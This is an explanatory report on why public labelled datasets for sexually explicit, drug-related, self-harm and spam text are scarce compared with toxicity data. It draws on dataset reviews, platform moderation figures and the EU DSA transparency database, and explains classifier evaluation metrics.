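# Gaps in public datasets for sexually explicit, drug-related, self-harm and spam content

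## The four categories and how labelled datasets are made

Automated content filters sort texts into those that a website, researcher or software developer will accept and those they will not. Most are classifiers, which are programs that give a text a score, or a yes or no, for each of several categories. Developers build classifiers from labelled datasets, collections of texts in which someone has marked what each text contains, and test them on other labelled texts. Researchers have published many such datasets for toxic language, meaning insults, harassment, profanity and hate speech. Public data on sexually explicit material, drugs and self-harm is much scarcer, and much of the data on spam is old. Platforms nonetheless act on all of these categories. *Detecting Abusive Language on Online Platforms* (Nakov, Nayak and colleagues, 2021) reports that both Facebook and Twitter had rules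 on nudity, illegal goods, self-harm and spam as well as hate speech.

Antypas, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media*, consider an analyst who has to remove sensitive posts from a large collection before sharing or studying the rest. Sensitive content here means anything that a platform removes, hides, restricts or labels under its rules, whether or not it insults anyone. There is plenty of public data on toxic language. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, gathered 77 public toxicity and hate-speech datasets containing 5.9 million snippets of text. But datasets on drugs or self-harm are small, out of date, closed to outsiders or built from a handful of search words.

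Companies that train language models face the same task on a much larger scale when they filter web pages for training. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), most of these companies block web addresses, match word lists or run a classifier. Word lists are the crudest of these methods, since some listed "bad words" also have inoffensive uses.

### What belongs in each category

The best-known definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API, a free service that has scored online comments since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it will probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Hate speech is a narrower category that covers attacks on people for a characteristic such as race, religion or disability. Nakov and colleagues describe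 a widely used public dataset of almost 160,000 Wikipedia comments with six classes (toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate), all of which concern hostility or coarse wording.

Sexually explicit content is text meant to arouse, or text that promotes sexual services. OpenAI's moderation service uses roughly this definition and excludes sex education and wellness. The category includes "New explicit video tonight, subscribers only" but not "Condoms also protect against infection, so keep using them with the pill", although a word list might well flag the second example. Legal definitions can differ. Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025) sets out the UK's statutory definition of pornographic content, which excludes anything that consists only of text, so an erotic story can break a platform's rules and still fall outside the legal definition.

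Antypas and colleagues class a post as drug-related if it encourages, promotes or glorifies the use of regulated drugs, or is about buying or selling them. Their instructions to labellers exclude posts that merely talk about drugs. The category would therefore include "Weed for sale, message me for today's prices" but not "Two years off opioids today, and the Tuesday group got me through the first winter". Meta's *Restricted Goods and Services* policy similarly bans trade in drugs but allows people to discuss the side effects of medicines or argue for a change in the law. Meta concedes in *Our Approach to Illicit Drugs and Supporting Communities* that overly broad enforcement risks cutting people off from recovery and support resources.

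Antypas and colleagues define self-harm content as content that depicts, promotes or glorifies harm to oneself, including suicide and eating disorders. This definition covers a post that presents suicide as admirable, but not an expression of grief such as "I lost my brother to suicide a year ago today and I still set a place for him."

Definitions of self-harm content differ on whether to include people writing about their own distress. OpenAI has one category for promoting or depicting self-harm, another for instructions, and a third for people saying they intend to hurt themselves. The UK definitions that Ofcom reproduces cover encouragement, promotion and instructions, but not statements of intent. A plea for help may therefore count as self-harm content under OpenAI's categories but not under the UK definitions. Ofcom also says recovery stories are hard to judge, because a well-meant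 account can include harmful detail or attract comments that do.

Spam is irrelevant, unsolicited content, or content that tries to draw attention away from a conversation to something outside the platform. A typical example is "FREE TOKENS today, follow, repost and message us to claim". A weekly newsletter full of discount codes looks similar, but it is spam only if the recipient never signed up for it, so the text alone may not be enough to decide the label.

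### Why a toxicity score misses polite text

None of the posts quoted above contains an insult, a threat or a swear word, so a classifier trained to detect hostility would not be expected to score the cannabis advert higher than an advert for a second-hand bicycle. Only one of the seven attributes on Perspective API's main list, "sexually explicit", matches one of the four categories. Antypas and colleagues worked from a longer list that adds a spam score, but nothing for drugs or self-harm.

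Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, measured the gap on 491 web pages that specialists at Microsoft had labelled for five kinds of harm. Perspective detected 51 percent of the harmful pages. It detected 55 percent of the harmful texts in a second collection, made up of short texts that OpenAI had labelled for sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content. Polite wording may not explain all the misses, because the five kinds of harm include conspiracy theories and misinformation, and the researchers had to cut long pages into pieces before Perspective could score them.

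Large language models use more than tone, but they also rely on wording. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four models to apply one criterion at a time. On posts from X-Sensitive, a dataset that covers all four categories and toxic language, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 90 percent of the posts with conspicuously sensitive wording and 30 percent of those with harmful intent. All four models also tended to flag mild, joking or quoted language that the criterion excluded. The test's correct answers came from another model's scores, which Zhang and colleagues checked against human judgment only on a sample, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

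### How researchers build a dataset

Making a labelled dataset starts with a taxonomy, a list of categories and their definitions. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its taxonomy. OpenAI divided sexual content into four levels, including an acceptable level for medical and educational material, where labellers can put advice about condoms. Markov, Zhang and colleagues argue that such subcategories reduce disagreement over borderline texts.

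The next step is to collect the texts, which together are called the corpus. This is difficult because the base rate, the share of all texts in a stream that belong to a category, can be very low. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04 percent involved self-harm, so 10,000 prompts drawn at random would yield about four examples. Most teams therefore search for texts that are likely to belong to the category. The most common method is keyword sampling, which skews the dataset because it collects only texts containing a word or phrase from a chosen list.

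OpenAI's team used active learning instead. A draft classifier scores a large set of unlabelled texts, people label those with high scores and those the classifier is least sure about, and the team retrains it on the newly labelled texts. In one comparison, this raised the share of self-harm texts among those sent for labelling from 0.09 to 1.85 percent. The team still needed initial data, and because public self-harm data was hard to find, it had the language model GPT-3 write synthetic examples.

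The labellers then need guidelines, with examples of what does and doesn't belong in each category. Markov and colleagues found that when instructions are vague, labellers fall back on their own judgment and the labels become inconsistent. Guidelines can also differ from the definition they are meant to apply. Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude or unreasonable and likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that its labelling instructions required only one of the two. As a result, Perspective learned a broader concept of toxicity than the published definition describes.

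Specialists, paid crowd workers or the researchers may label the texts. Several people usually read each text, and the team then combines their labels, for example by majority vote or by discussion until they agree. Some teams don't read the texts and instead infer a proxy label from where a text appeared or who posted it. They might label every post in a drug forum as drug-related.

Where two or more people have labelled the same texts, the team can measure how far they agree. Raw agreement flatters rare categories. Suppose two labellers each mark 5 percent of texts as drug-related, entirely at random. They will still agree on 90.5 percent of texts (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), nearly always because both said no. Kappa statistics correct for this:

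kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two labellers agree on 95 percent of texts, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47. Krippendorff's alpha similarly accounts for chance, and is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also works with more than two labellers and when some labels are missing. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two specialists who labelled the web pages for Mendu and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.77. People who have learned the same mistaken rule will also agree with each other, so labels can have high agreement and still be wrong.

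Finally, the team splits the dataset into a training set for the classifier to learn from, a smaller validation set for tuning its settings, and a test set that they keep aside until the end. Mendu and colleagues split a larger collection 90%, 5% and 5%, after labelling it with a language model instead of people. A good score on that test set means the classifier reproduces the language model's labels, which is a weaker result than matching human readers.

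Even a careful split tests a classifier only on texts like those in its training data. A classifier that does well on this test can still do poorly if the texts it is later used on differ from its training texts, a problem called distribution shift. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's own traffic, where texts were usually much longer.

### Precision, recall and F1

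Imagine a test set of 1,000 posts, of which 200 contain toxic language and 20 are drug-related. A classifier produces these results:

| Category | Posts in category | Posts flagged | Flagged correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | 200 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Drugs | 20 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that belong to the category. For drugs, that is 6 of 10, or 0.60. Recall is the share of posts in the category that the classifier flags, which for drugs is 6 of 20, or 0.30. Flagging more readily usually raises recall and lowers precision. Whether false alarms or missed posts matter more depends on the use. A team looking for people at risk of suicide may accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer people.

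F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For drugs this gives 2 × 0.60 × 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.40, which is closer to the lower figure than the ordinary average of 0.45. Macro-F1 is the ordinary average of F1 over the categories, here (0.90 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.65, so the 20 drug posts count as much as the 200 toxic ones. Calculating F1 from all the flags together would give about 0.87 and largely hide the failure on drugs. When posts are classified only as sensitive or not sensitive, macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for those two classes.

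Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless for rare categories. The classifier above makes 18 mistakes about drugs in 1,000 posts (14 misses and 4 false alarms), so its accuracy is 98.2 percent. A program that never flagged anything would score 98.0 percent. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their labellers, and switched to a separate F1 score for each category.

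### Ways to put the labels to work

With enough labelled examples, an analyst can fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further for a specific classification task. Zero-shot classification needs no examples, because the prompt describes the categories and the model sorts the text. A few-shot prompt adds a few labelled examples. Both prompting methods still require a labelled test set to measure how many posts the model misses.

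Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models trained to classify text by a safety taxonomy. Users can put their own definitions in the prompt, which helps when the taxonomy lacks a category they need. Mendu and colleagues tried this with Llama Guard 3 on the OpenAI texts. F1 was 0.66 with the model's built-in categories, 0.68 with OpenAI's definitions in the prompt, and 0.70 when the prompt also included two examples per category.

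A moderation API is an online service that returns category scores for a text or image, so the analyst doesn't have to run a model. OpenAI's version is free and gives scores from 0 to 1 in thirteen categories. It has no category for spam or drugs, though the "illicit" category, which covers advice on committing illicit acts, may catch some drug posts. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that rules based on particular scores may need recalibration as a result. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective, another moderation API.

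## What public datasets cover, counted against platform rules and moderation records

One way to measure the gap is to count the public datasets in each category and compare the totals with what platforms ban and remove. Because the main dataset catalogues each cover one field of research, this comparison has to combine several dataset reviews with surveys of platform rules and platforms' own published enforcement figures.

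### Platform rules and research tasks

Nakov and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked for the moderation company CheckStep, compared platform rules with research in 2021. They read the policies of five large technology companies and five more specialised platforms, looking for 19 kinds of content. The specialised platforms were Bumble (dating), TikTok, Patient (a medical forum), Reddit and Twitch (live video, mostly of games). For the four categories and hate speech, they found:

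| Content | Named in the rules | Covered by a broader clause, or only for some services | No clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and pornography | Facebook, Twitter, Apple, Bumble, TikTok, Patient, Reddit, Twitch | Google, Amazon | None |
| Illegal goods | Facebook, Twitter, Bumble, TikTok, Reddit | Google, Apple, Amazon, Patient, Twitch | None |
| Spam | Facebook, Twitter, Google, Amazon, Bumble, TikTok, Reddit, Twitch | None | Apple, Patient |
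| Self-harm | Facebook, Twitter, Google, TikTok, Twitch | Reddit | Apple, Amazon, Bumble, Patient |
| Hate speech | Facebook, Twitter, Google, Apple, Bumble, TikTok, Patient, Reddit, Twitch | Amazon | None |

Drugs had no row of their own. The closest match, "illegal goods", covers a lot besides drugs. Self-harm had the most gaps, with four of the ten platforms having no clause on it, including Patient, where people discuss their illnesses. The other six (Facebook, Twitter, Google, TikTok, Reddit and Twitch) had some rule on each of nudity, illegal goods, spam and self-harm.

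By contrast, Nakov and colleagues grouped the research under hate speech, offensive language, aggression, toxic comments, cyberbullying and abusive language, with further work on trolls and malicious accounts. The datasets they describe include more than 24,000 English tweets labelled as hate speech, profanity or neither, and 15,000 Facebook posts and comments in English and Hindi labelled for aggression. Another, OLID, has 14,000 English tweets labelled for whether they are offensive and whom they target. Spam comes up only in work on detecting spam accounts and websites. Nakov and colleagues describe no dataset for self-harm, drugs or sexually explicit text.

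The survey's scope explains part of this gap. Nakov and colleagues set out to review abusive-language detection, so they had no reason to list a dataset that mental health researchers had built to study suicide risk. Their comparison is good evidence that the field most closely tied to content moderation was working on a narrow part of what platforms prohibit, but weaker evidence that nobody had collected the missing data.

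Nakov and colleagues put more weight on a legal mismatch. Platforms have to remove unlawful content, but a classifier that uses only the meaning of a text can't account for what is legal in each country. The researchers wanted academics and companies to work together on narrower categories that match specific points in platform policies. A drug category of that kind would have to separate selling from discussion, as Meta's rules do.

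### Catalogues of datasets

Nakov and colleagues took their count of datasets from *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data*, a 2021 review by Bertie Vidgen and Leon Derczynski that analysed 64 datasets. Around half cover only English. Most of the others are in European languages, although there are also datasets in Hindi and Indonesian, and six contain Arabic text. Twitter is the main source. Most have fewer than 50,000 entries, and half have fewer than 5,000.

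So even toxic language is well covered only compared with the other categories. It has many datasets, but a typical one is small, in English and taken from Twitter. Hartmann and colleagues gathered 77 datasets in 2026, but they used different selection criteria, so the difference between 64 and 77 doesn't show how much the number of datasets has grown.

*Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025), a more recent and broader review, covers 140 publications found through Google Scholar, Springer and a library of information-systems research. The datasets cover 32 languages, but English appears more than a hundred times and Twitter is again the main source. To qualify, a publication had to present a new dataset of toxic content about people or groups of people. The list of topics includes spam, phishing and pornographic content, the last often as part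 of research on harassment, but not drugs or self-harm. A drug advert isn't about a person or group, so the entry rule would exclude most drug datasets, and their absence from the review doesn't show that none exist.

A category can be absent from a review even when data on it exist, and spam is the clearest example. Singhal, Ling and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, compared the guidelines of 14 social media platforms with more than 200 research papers. They noted "numerous works" on moderating spam, malware and phishing links, but left them out to concentrate on hate speech and misinformation, where definitions are still in dispute. A count of spam datasets based on this review would therefore be close to zero, even though spam has a large literature of its own.

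Language-model safety has produced another large group of datasets. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 that researchers published between June 2018 and December 2024, and sorted them by purpose:

| Purpose | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Several aspects of safety at once | 53 |
| Social and demographic bias | 33 |
| One specific aspect of safety | 25 |
| Ethical and social values | 23 |
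| Other, including data for moderating chats | 10 |

Some of the 53 broad datasets may well include requests about suicide or drugs, but they mostly consist of prompts for testing how a language model responds, which is a different task from labelling what people post. A developer can use a question about what dose is lethal to test whether a model will answer it, but the question is of little help in recognising a post that glorifies an overdose or distinguishing it from one by a grieving friend.

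Few of the texts come from real use. Röttger and colleagues found that about half of the datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who created them. Language models generated all of the text in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Of the 59 datasets released in 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older ones, so the total of 144 overstates how much independent material exists. Most of the datasets (113) are only in English.

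### What Facebook removes

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish figures on their moderation. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counts the content that Facebook removed in the EU between January and June 2025, excluding adverts and Marketplace listings. The table lists the policies closest to the four categories and to toxic language, with percentages calculated from Meta's counts.

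| Facebook policy | Items removed | Share of all removals | Share removed by automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 46.0% | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 12.1% | 94% |
| Restricted goods and services | 1,612,707 | 6.8% | 71% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 5.7% | 15% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 3.9% | 49% |
| Adult sexual solicitation and sexually explicit language | 645,031 | 2.7% | 78% |
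| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,042 | 0.6% | 68% |
| All removals, including other policies | 23,800,120 | 100% | 81% |

The policies on spam, sexual content, restricted goods and self-harm account for 68 percent of these removals. Hateful conduct and bullying together make up just under 10 percent. Even without spam, removals in the other three categories outnumber those for hateful conduct and bullying by more than two to one. Based on the dataset reviews, one would expect roughly the reverse.

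The drug figure is the hardest to determine, because the restricted goods category also includes firearms. Meta counts drugs separately only for demotions, where it leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. It demoted 167,246 items under the drugs heading and 48,115 for hateful conduct, but cautions that a demoted post hasn't necessarily broken any rule.

The table also counts text, images, video and links together. A photograph counts towards nudity just as a written description would, so most of those 2.9 million removals may have little to do with text classifiers. The row for solicitation and explicit language is probably closer to the sexual text that this gap concerns. It's less than a quarter the size of the nudity row, but about 70 percent of the hateful conduct total.

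High automation doesn't prove that Facebook has good text classifiers for these categories, because only one of the three kinds of technology Meta describes uses AI to assess new content. Of the other two, one limits how quickly an account can post, and the other finds copies of material that Meta has already judged to break its rules. These two suit spam especially well, since spammers post quickly and repeat themselves, but they would do little to identify a newly written post encouraging self-harm.

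The ranking is different again for legal complaints. Over the same six months, authorities in EU countries sent Facebook 1,965 orders to act against illegal content, of which 391 concerned hateful conduct and none concerned suicide or self-injury. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, reports a similar pattern for the second half of 2025, on much smaller numbers. Of about 120 notices of illegal content, 38 were about hate speech, seven about sexually explicit material, two about promoting self-harm and one about spam. Researchers who chose topics by legal complaints would therefore put hate speech near the top, rather than spam, which ranks first by removals.

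### Removals, prevalence and severity

A removal count depends on how much violating content people post and how hard the platform looks for it. Meta acknowledges on the spam page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that spammers' tactics and its own ability to detect them drive the number. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* attributes a fall in spam removals on Facebook to changes in enforcement, and a rise in appeals over the same period to a bug that removed too much. A quarterly fall in removals may therefore mean less spam, looser enforcement or a software fix.

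Some removals are also mistakes. Meta's latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives an enforcement precision of around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. If precision were the same in every category, about one in eleven Facebook removals in each would be wrong. The overall figure doesn't show whether the error rate is higher for drugs or self-harm, where a recovery story can resemble prohibited content.

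The count also leaves out what the platform missed. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the accuracy figures that eight platforms reported for their automated systems in the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a recall of 0.52 and Instagram 0.73. Facebook's figure, taken at face value, means its systems missed almost half of what they should have caught. YouTube's figure for user content was 0.0015, so low that it may reflect how YouTube calculated it. None of these overall figures separates spam from self-harm, and recall may be very different for the two.

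Prevalence comes closer to measuring how much violating content people see. Meta uses labelled samples to estimate the share of content views that go to violating material. On Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, it estimated 0.10 to 0.11 percent for nudity and sexual activity, and 0.15 to 0.16 percent for violent and graphic content. By these estimates, people saw graphic content more often than nudity, yet in the EU removal figures for early 2025, nudity outnumbered graphic content by about 110 to one (2,884,181 items against 26,177). The figures cover different periods and regions, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Prevalence also gives more weight to widely viewed posts, and Meta demoted far more graphic content than it removed.

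Prevalence estimates can change even when the amount of violating content does not. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in one quarter. Meta attributed this to better reviewer training and a new review process, which had changed how people labelled the samples. In the same post, Meta announced that it would begin using AI to help measure prevalence. In the following report, it estimated nudity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10 to 0.11, and credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but the change in measurement makes it harder to know how much of the fall was real.

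These numbers don't measure severity, so volume would be a poor guide to which datasets researchers should build next. Facebook removed about 74 times as much spam as self-harm content, but one missed post encouraging suicide could do more harm than thousands of fake giveaways. Meta considers severity when it decides what its human reviewers see first, and it gives posts about suicide as an example of high-severity content.

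### The EU database and its catch-all category

Under the DSA, online platforms send the European Commission a statement of reasons when they restrict someone's content or account. The Commission publishes the statements in its *DSA Transparency Database*, but not the posts they refer to. This public record of individual decisions should make platforms easier to compare. In August 2026 the database showed 3.71 billion statements from 365 platforms over the previous 180 days.

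Most of that total has little to do with social media, so category counts across the whole database mainly reflect shopping. Google Shopping alone files hundreds of millions of statements a month for products it has delisted, according to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a personal project that reorganises the data by platform and month. The most common category was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", followed by unsafe or prohibited products, then consumer information.

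Restricting the count to social media doesn't solve the problem, because the categories don't match the ones this report covers. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the categories platforms must choose from. It has categories for self-harm and for illegal or harmful speech, and an optional keyword for hate speech, but no category or keyword called spam or drugs. A platform could file a drug advert under prohibited products, but a post glorifying drug use has no obvious place.

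Sexual content had its own category, "Pornography or sexualized content", until the Commission revised the list on 1 July 2025. The revision dropped that category and renamed the catch-all "Scope of platform service" as "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the catch-all's keywords now include nudity and adult sexual material. Platforms don't have to add a keyword and seldom do, so statements about sexual content can be hard to tell apart from those about unrelated breaches of the rules.

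Ranucci and colleagues argue that the design of the list may be partly to blame. Anything that a platform's terms prohibit is also a violation of those terms, so a moderator can correctly choose either the specific category or the catch-all. To test how well the list fits real rules, they had GPT-4.1 assign the list's categories to passages from the terms of 31 online services. It used the catch-all 1,330 times, more than any other category, and self-harm 101 times. But the model assigned categories far too readily. Only about 30 percent of its choices for the specific categories matched those of the one person who checked a sample, so the overlap between the list's categories is better evidence for their argument than these totals.

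The older studies of the database don't fill the gap. *Trading nuance for scale?* covers 439 million statements from eight social media platforms between September 2023 and January 2024, when the previous categories applied. Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million from the same platforms in the second half of 2025. The monthly rates are similar, at 110 million and 105 million, but a change in the sexual content figures between the two periods could simply reflect the new categories.

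Many of the newer statements aren't about posts, either. Trujillo and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of Meta's statements were about accounts. X marked nearly all of its roughly 220,000 statements as synthetic media and only a few dozen as text. Pinterest, a site built around images, filed 169 million statements, almost as many as Facebook. A researcher therefore can't use the total to estimate how much text platforms remove in any category.

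The same platforms also publish summary reports, and since early 2026 these have used the database's categories. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents this as a way to check one source against the other. Trujillo and colleagues made that check for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
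|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

The two columns should agree. Meta's figures nearly do, but YouTube reported about 176 times as many actions as it had entered in the database. A ranking of platforms by how much they moderate would therefore be very different depending on the source.

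Sources that agree on the total can still disagree on individual categories. The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a British suicide prevention charity, compared Meta's database entries on suicide and self-harm with the worldwide figures Meta reported voluntarily for the first quarter of 2024. Assuming that the EU's share of these actions matched its share of Meta's users, the database held 7.6 percent of the expected entries for Facebook and 8.5 percent for Instagram. Self-harm posts may not be spread evenly across the world, but the EU's rate would have to be less than a tenth of the global average to explain the difference. The database may therefore have contained only a small fraction of Meta's EU cases in early 2024, even though self-harm is the only one of the four categories it has tracked by name throughout.

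## Why research data gathered around toxicity and hate speech

There are several plausible reasons why public datasets concentrate on toxicity. Competitions supplied free data, other research fields took up the remaining categories, and law, privacy and platform access limit what people can collect or share. Each of these is fairly easy to document, but it is much harder to show how much of the gap each one produced. Most of them also explain the gap in one or two of the four categories much better than in the others.

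### Competitions and public pressure

In a shared task, organisers publish a labelled dataset, research teams build classifiers with it, and the organisers score every entry on the same test set. *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2022* (2022) lists several shared tasks on hostile language. In TRAC, which began in 2018, teams sorted Facebook comments by level of aggression. HatEval covered hate speech against immigrants and women in 2019, and OffensEval covered offensive tweets in 2019 and 2020.

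These competitions were popular. About 800 teams signed up for the first OffensEval and 115 submitted results (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019, *SemEval-2019 Task 6*). The organisers built the OLID dataset for the event and ranked entries by macro-F1, so later researchers could compare a new classifier with many earlier ones. HASOC, a series on hate speech and offensive content, started in 2019. Its third edition had 102 registered teams, 65 of which submitted a total of 652 sets of results (*Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021*, 2021).

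Researchers also reused data across competitions. Some OffensEval teams trained models on TRAC's data and older toxicity datasets, and researchers had earlier used Wikipedia comments from another competition as extra training data for TRAC. Nakov and colleagues report that the 2020 OffensEval added a dataset of nine million English tweets with partly automatic labels. Other researchers adapted OLID's categories for Arabic, Danish, Greek and Turkish.

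None of this helps much with the other categories. Under OLID's definition of offensive language, a classifier that flagged a politely worded drug advert would produce a false positive.

Competitions mattered more because researchers had few other ways to share data. In their review of abuse datasets, Vidgen and Derczynski knew of no successful initiative for sharing them beyond competitions and ad hoc uploads to sites such as GitHub. But competitions probably didn't start the trend, because the three datasets they describe as dominating the field date from 2016 and 2017, before TRAC, OffensEval or HASOC existed.

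Vidgen and Derczynski attribute the field's growth partly to greater recognition of the harm online abuse causes, and partly to regulation. Their examples of regulation include Germany's NetzDG law on social networks and the EU's code of conduct on hate speech, under which platforms review illegal hate speech within 24 hours. An earlier review they cite counted 50 publications on online hate in 2005 and 550 in 2018. Competitions probably strengthened an interest that public pressure had already created. This explanation would also fit the legal orders Facebook received in the EU, which included some about hateful conduct but none about self-harm.

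Competitions don't explain the gap in self-harm data well, because mental health researchers had them too. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) used Twitter data from a 2015 competition at CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. *Survey and Experiments on Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* (2025) lists a later CLPsych task that used University of Maryland data on suicide risk. *Quantifying the Suicidal Tendency on Social Media* (2021) mentions a series of tasks at CLEF, a European evaluation forum, on the early detection of depression, anorexia and self-harm. These competitions don't seem to have produced the kind of data that moderators need.

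### Separate research fields

One reason is that mental health researchers often want to identify people at risk, while moderators need to know whether a particular post breaks a rule. Of the 63 abuse datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, 62 have labels for individual posts and only one has labels for users. The labels in the Maryland data describe users. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of Suicide Ideation Detection using Deep Learning* (Long, Cabral and colleagues, 2022) classified posts, so it gave every post its author's risk level. A harmless post by someone at severe risk therefore counted as a severe-risk post.

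Mental health researchers may also discard material that a moderation dataset would need. *MindSET* (2025), a benchmark for mental health research, excludes content considered "not safe for work", a common label for sexual material. This is reasonable when studying depression, but it removes posts that involve both sexual content and self-harm.

The objection is stronger for spam, where there may be no gap at all. Antypas and colleagues acknowledge that both computational linguists and computer security researchers have studied spam detection widely. Vidgen and Derczynski dropped "spam" as a search term because it returned too many irrelevant publications, so their catalogue can't show how much spam data exists.

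Spam data is generally available, but recent social media spam that is also labelled for the other categories is scarce. Antypas and colleagues found that researchers had rarely studied spam alongside other problematic content. They name one exception, a 2018 Twitter dataset that also covers abusive and hateful language.

Joining separate datasets doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a tweet advertises pills with a spam link. In a spam dataset, it would have a spam label but no drug label, so a classifier trained on the merged data might treat it as an example of a tweet that isn't about drugs. The original teams would also have searched for texts in different ways and given their labellers different instructions. Vidgen and Derczynski warn of a similar problem in abuse datasets, where even two teams working on the same task can produce incompatible labels.

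Moderation records would be a better source, since moderators deal with spam, sexual posts and insults in the same job. But professional moderators labelled only three of the 63 abuse datasets. Vidgen and Derczynski quote an earlier review which found that platforms typically don't share moderated content because of privacy, ethical and public relations concerns. This could explain part of the gap in all four categories, although it also limits hate-speech research.

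For drugs, the division between fields is more of an inference. Antypas and colleagues cite several studies on detecting discussions of drugs, published between 2015 and 2022, so researchers hadn't entirely neglected the subject. If public health researchers did most of this work, they may have had little reason to separate adverts from other mentions, since both can help them track drug use. That could explain why their data is a poor fit for moderation.

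### Legal limits on sexual material

The clearest legal barrier concerns sexual material involving minors. Okulska and Wiśnios (2023), in *Towards Harmful Erotic Content Detection through Coreference-Driven Contextual Analysis*, tried to separate harmful erotic stories in Polish, including those about minors, from harmless ones. They report that legal and ethical restrictions on using real abuse material have led researchers to use indirect evidence such as file names and metadata.

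Okulska and Wiśnios collected about 28,000 sentences from online stories to train a general classifier for sexual content, but for the harmful category they had only a few hundred full stories, including the harmless ones used for comparison. A legal institution that handles such incidents had commissioned the collection of the harmful stories, and its professional moderators had classified them as part of their daily work. Most research groups don't have a partner like this. Okulska and Wiśnios also couldn't fill the gap with synthetic stories, because restrictions on language models prevented them from generating any.

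The law can explain the shortage of one kind of sexual text, but not why there are so few datasets of ordinary sexual content. Legal restrictions also vary by country, and some of the stories that the Polish moderators considered harmful are legal in some places.

Legal problems can still affect work on adult material, because researchers don't know in advance what they will find. Jangra, Almahmoud and colleagues (2025) collected nine years of posts from 15 large adult forums on Reddit for *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online*. Some posts suggested that people were sharing intimate images without consent or trading material involving minors. The researchers reported these posts to a charity and law enforcement.

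The researchers' ethics protocol did not allow them to release the dataset. Instead, they published their classifier, which moderators can use without access to the posts. But other researchers can't check the labels it was trained on or relabel the posts for a different purpose.

People who collect drug adverts or spam are unlikely to face comparable legal risks, so this cause probably explains little about those two categories.

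### Privacy and research ethics

Privacy is the best-documented reason for the shortage of public self-harm data. Long and colleagues write that researchers rarely release suicide datasets because of privacy concerns and the stigma of mental illness and suicide. They got the Maryland data directly from the university. For their second dataset, they had to repeat earlier researchers' work by searching 1.6 million tweets for suicide-related phrases and having three people label 660 of the results.

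Some dataset creators share their data only with people who sign an agreement. The agreement for *SMHD* (2018), a collection of Reddit posts by people who reported a mental health diagnosis, forbids recipients from contacting users, trying to identify them or linking them to other information. It also forbids publishing any of the posts, since even an excerpt could reveal who wrote it.

The terms have changed little since then. *MindTailor* (2026) introduces ReddiSupp, a dataset of Reddit posts by people seeking emotional support. Applicants for access also need an institutional affiliation and a suitable research purpose, and they can't share even one example post.

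These agreements probably affect moderation more than mental health research. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (2025) presents restricted access as a way to prevent non-clinical or commercial use of the data. Training a filter for a company's website would be both non-clinical and commercial.

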